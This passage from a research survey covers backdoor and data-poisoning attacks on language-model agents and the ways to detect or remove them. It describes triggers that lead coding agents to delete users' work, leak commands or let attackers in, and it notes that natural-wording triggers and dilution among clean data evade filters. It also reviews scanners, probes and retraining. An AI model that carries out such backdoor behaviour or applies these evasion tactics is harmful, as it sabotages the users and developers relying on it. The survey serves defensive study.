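AprielGuard found more than two thirds of the poisoned examples in the browsing data without a false alarm, but only about a tenth of those in the customer service data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer service records because they contained addresses and card numbers, as such records normally do.

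The researchers point out that even AprielGuard would have left more than 350 poisoned browsing examples, and their direct attack began to work at 225. But they measured that threshold with a different model and a different kind of poisoned example, so it is only a rough guide to what the remaining examples would do.

They also think that the injected text disabled some of the guardrails. The evidence for this is thin because Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard had already caught less than 1% of the poisoned examples in the direct attack, which contained no injected instructions. Scanners designed to find injections, such as those that Pulipaka and colleagues tried on documents, might do better on these records, but they would not help with records like those in the direct attack, where the trigger looks like ordinary page text.

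Natural-looking triggers worked better than random strings. With 5% of the browsing data poisoned, a trigger in ordinary wording succeeded in 98.2% of cases, while a random string of the same length succeeded in 8.4%. In pretraining, Hu and colleagues also found that their ordinary trigger worked far better than their rare one. A search for strange strings would therefore miss the more effective attacks in both studies.

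### Datasets and models from other people

Many developers download a dataset or a finished model that someone else has published instead of collecting their own records. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

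Three of the post's authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning a coding model and publishing it. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 tasks that a larger model had solved in Claude Code. They added roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned records (25% or 50% of that number) and fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The poisoned records were meant to train the agent to delete the user's work, leak the user's commands or let the attacker into the computer when it came across a trigger in a file or a tool's output.

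On tasks similar to the training data, the attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time with either amount. On five software projects the models had not seen, the success rates were 33% to 63% with the smaller amount and 84% to 95% with the larger. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore have overstated how reliably the weaker backdoors worked. The models almost never took the harmful action without the trigger.

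The backdoor also carried over to other software, though less reliably. In a separate comparison, the attack succeeded in Claude Code in 97% of cases with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. In Codex, where the agent must write its commands in a different form, the rates were 37% and 63%.

Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows average scores on two programming benchmarks and the success rate of one attack.

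| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion | Poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion | Poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion | After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

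Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. This fits the smaller model, which ended up better than the original on one benchmark. The larger model's overall scores hardly recovered. It came close to the original, or passed it, only when the researchers excluded the tasks on which it ran out of time. A user who compared the published model with the original might notice that the published one took longer to finish.

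The attacker here controls the data, the training method and the finished model. Someone who controls only a web page could include the trigger for such a backdoor but could not create the backdoor. Anyone can publish a model or a dataset, though, so the main obstacle is persuading other people to use it. In the versions that worked on unfamiliar projects, the model learned to mention the trigger in its written reasoning before it acted, so a user who read that reasoning might notice something wrong.

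### What further training does to these backdoors

Reinforcement learning in *Kerkoporta* left the backdoor almost unchanged. Boisvert and colleagues got the same result when they gave a poisoned customer service model 200 clean tasks to practise on. The share of tasks it completed rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while attack success stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, so it would not have penalised a leak even if the trigger had appeared.

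Fine-tuning on clean records also did little to remove the backdoors. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues took models trained on data that was a quarter or half poisoned, then trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in customer service tasks and at 100% in browsing tasks. Souly and colleagues, however, had removed a backdoor almost completely with about 100,000 clean examples. The unusually heavy poisoning may explain why the backdoors lasted in Boisvert's study, but the two studies also used different models and different amounts of clean training.

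Using a larger model did not prevent the attack either. With 5% of the customer service data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model and in more than 99% with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Agents that rewrite their own tools

Some coding agents revise their own tools and standing instructions as they work. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested whether poisoned practice tasks could make such an agent build insecure code into its tools. In one test, the tasks rewarded programs with a hidden way to export data.

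Neither of the two models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, wrote a tool that added the flaw by default and then used that tool on ordinary work. gpt-oss-120b wrote one tool that always inserted the flaw but never called the tool on the neutral tasks that followed. Qwen3.5-397B twice wrote tools that copied the flaw only where a project already contained it.

In another test, a less conspicuous flaw did spread. The practice tasks favoured an unsafe way of reading configuration files, and the agents kept using unnecessarily permissive methods in later tasks where the safe one would have been enough. An attacker would have to control the practice tasks to cause this, and a web page alone would not give them that control.

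## Detecting and removing backdoors in a trained model

Unlike a planted note, a backdoor has no entry a user could read or delete. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts backdoors with malware in a model's files, which security scanners can look for. Ordinary performance tests don't reveal a backdoor either, since the poisoned agents Hu and colleagues trained scored about as well as clean ones.

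Developers have several ways to respond, and these differ in what a developer must already know.

| Option | What the developer needs | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The data, and often an idea of what poisoned text looks like | Loss of clean data | Mostly fine-tuning sets and multimodal data |
| Tracing a bad output to its source | The training data and an example of the bad behaviour | A search of the data, then retraining | Small fine-tuned models |
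| Searching for the trigger | The model's files | Running the model many times | Fine-tuned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Comparing internal activity | A similar model assumed to be clean, and ordinary prompts | A short fine-tuning run | Open models from several families |
| Further clean training | Clean data | More training | Models with up to 8 billion parameters, and small agents |
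| Targeted unlearning | The trigger, or the kind of behaviour to remove | Extra training, often adjusted to each model | Small models with known backdoors |
| Returning to an earlier checkpoint | When the poisoned text arrived, and which text to remove | Up to a full training run | No direct test in the studies below |

### Filtering the data and tracing its sources

Graf and colleagues point out that the standard web-text filters were not designed to catch attacks. They suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. A developer could do this without knowing anything about the attack, but it would also reduce the amount of honest discussion in the data.

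Filters for poisoned examples work well when those examples stand out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried two such filters on a standard fine-tuning attack that inserted an odd word. One looked for unusual word frequencies and the other had a language model review the examples, and both caught every poisoned example. Against a subtler attack, the same kinds of filter caught less than 6%, even when the reviewing model had a full description of the attack. In the main tests, though, the attacker supplied all the training examples, which someone planting web pages could not do.

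Hiding a few poisoned examples among many clean ones can also defeat filters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most filters detected none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results for multimodal data, such as images with captions. Across 19 datasets, its filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. The filter may not work as well on plain web text. Even if it did, it would wrongly remove about 170 million of the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix.

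A developer who learns of a bad output can try to trace it to the training examples that caused it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this called CodeTracer. A language model first summarises what is unsafe about code that a user has reported. The tool then finds similar code in the fine-tuning data, and the language model judges whether each match has the same flaw. The researchers tested CodeTracer on code-completion models, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, and report high accuracy against ten types of attack. However, the tool can only be used after someone has noticed and reported the bad code.

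Other results on tracing are mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision on a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, when the researchers already had a prompt that set off the backdoor. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), some tracing methods did no better than random choice. Even a perfect trace leaves the model unchanged, though the developer can use it to exclude the poisoned examples when retraining.

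### Searching for the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings, and some of the output reproduces training examples.
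2. It collects fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. With a trigger present, the model tends to process the fragment separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

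The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed hostile phrase, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. Because that sample is small, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. At that rate, false alarms could outnumber real detections in a large public collection with few backdoored models.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches.

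It is unclear whether the scanner would find a backdoor that came from web pages. Bullwinkel and colleagues created their backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples were poisoned, which made the models unusually likely to memorise them. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents during pretraining might reproduce much less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored, where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

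The method also looks mainly for fixed pieces of text. It might miss the ordinary trigger in Hu and colleagues' study, which was a whole type of text. *MetaBackdoor* describes triggers that depend on the information a model uses to track word positions, so there may be no suspicious phrase to find.

The scanner's last step used a different test for each of the two behaviours. This step doesn't require knowing the attacker's exact aim, but it does require a test that can detect the change in behaviour. Neither existing test was designed to detect a preference for Alder kettles.

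### Reading internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues take a second model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the ones where the models' internal activity differs most.

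The test covered eight backdoored models and 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. The score measured how well the method placed groups related to the backdoor among the top ten, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order, so an investigator reading the top of the list would often find a clue to the trigger.

The clue appears only if some prompts resemble the trigger, and the researchers deliberately included a few that did. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger related to a popular subject but less so for a meaningless string. A large difference also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, since the researchers used the same method to look for political censorship in Chinese models.

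Probes, the small classifiers that Pulipaka and colleagues used to find planted text in documents, can also detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier work in which probes scored above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored models, even when the probes' training examples did not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that testing a model this way requires prompts that set off the backdoor. This is a serious obstacle before release, but in a deployed agent the attacker or an unsuspecting user would supply the trigger, and the probe could then raise an alarm. A probe may still fail on another family of models or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it.

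Finding the internal signal of a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so they could check whether each intervention had worked.

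### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data requires no knowledge of the backdoor, but its effects are hard to predict. Results in the earlier experiments ranged from almost complete removal to almost no change. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to measure how much of the backdoor remains.

Early progress in removing a backdoor can be misleading too. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The Sleeper Agents study also tried adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to bring out its bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this training made the backdoors harder to detect.

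Targeted unlearning is more efficient if the developer knows what to remove, as Souly and colleagues found when they trained models on examples of the correct behaviour. If a scanner recovers a working trigger, the developer could write similar examples that contain it. Other versions of the trigger might still work, so the developer would have to test those too.

Some methods don't require the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that encourage a chosen bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested. The developer still has to choose which behaviour to target, which is easier for leaking passwords than for an unknown commercial preference. Another approach, pruning, removes the parts of the network that seem to carry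 the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider retraining-based removal impractical on a large scale because it is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also discard the affected training and start again from an earlier saved copy. This is fairly simple if the backdoor came from fine-tuning and the original model is clean. The developer removes the poisoned examples and repeats the fine-tuning.

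Removing a backdoor is much harder after pretraining, because poisoned web pages may be scattered throughout the data. Graf and colleagues warn that developers may have to retrain from scratch. Souly and colleagues resumed training from saved copies of Pythia to add backdoors, not to remove them.

Their main experiment does suggest when an earlier copy might help. With 250 poisoned documents spread through the data, models acquired the gibberish backdoor between about 45% and 75% of the way through pretraining, depending on the model. At 40%, a model would have seen about 100 of the documents, and 100 were never enough to create the backdoor. Restarting from a copy saved at that point and removing the other 150 would probably have prevented it. The developer would still have to find those 150 documents, since the backdoor would probably return if they stayed in the data, and then repeat 60%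 of pretraining and all of post-training.

### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

In 2025, Anthropic called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A developer who keeps the data can check it again years later with methods that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the text.

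This argument assumes that the developer has kept the data, continues to check it, and eventually has a method that can detect the attack. It applies less to people who download a model without its training data. It also assumes that the developer finds the backdoor before it does serious harm and can afford to remove it.

Hu and colleagues are less optimistic about inspecting the data. They argue that, because a small amount of poisoned text can be enough, filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, even those written as ordinary prose. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by limiting its permissions or requiring confirmation for risky commands. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando co-wrote both this study and the 250-document study that Anthropic was describing, so the two positions do not come from separate groups of researchers.

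How good a filter has to be depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs:

Documents to plant = documents that must survive / (1 − recall)

A filter with TraceGuard's recall of 98.4% would miss 1.6% of poisoned documents, so an attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to get about 15,600 as far as the filter. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%, that would take about 12 million attempts to post comments, compared with about 190,000 without the extra filter. An imperfect filter could therefore make the attack much harder, provided it worked this well on web text.

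Hu and colleagues' own results also suggest that a filter may not always need near-perfect recall. With the rare trigger, the backdoor almost disappeared from the largest agent when they planted a tenth as many documents, the share that a filter with 90% recall would miss. But they compared only single training runs, and they did not repeat the comparison with the more dangerous ordinary trigger.

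Checking an agent's actions can work without any knowledge of the trigger or the training data. As with planted memories, it works only if the harmful action is recognisable and the agent cannot bypass the check. A command to download and run an unknown program is easy to recognise, but a subtle flaw in a long piece of code may not be. Blocking the action also leaves the backdoor in the model, so the check has to stay in place wherever someone uses the model.
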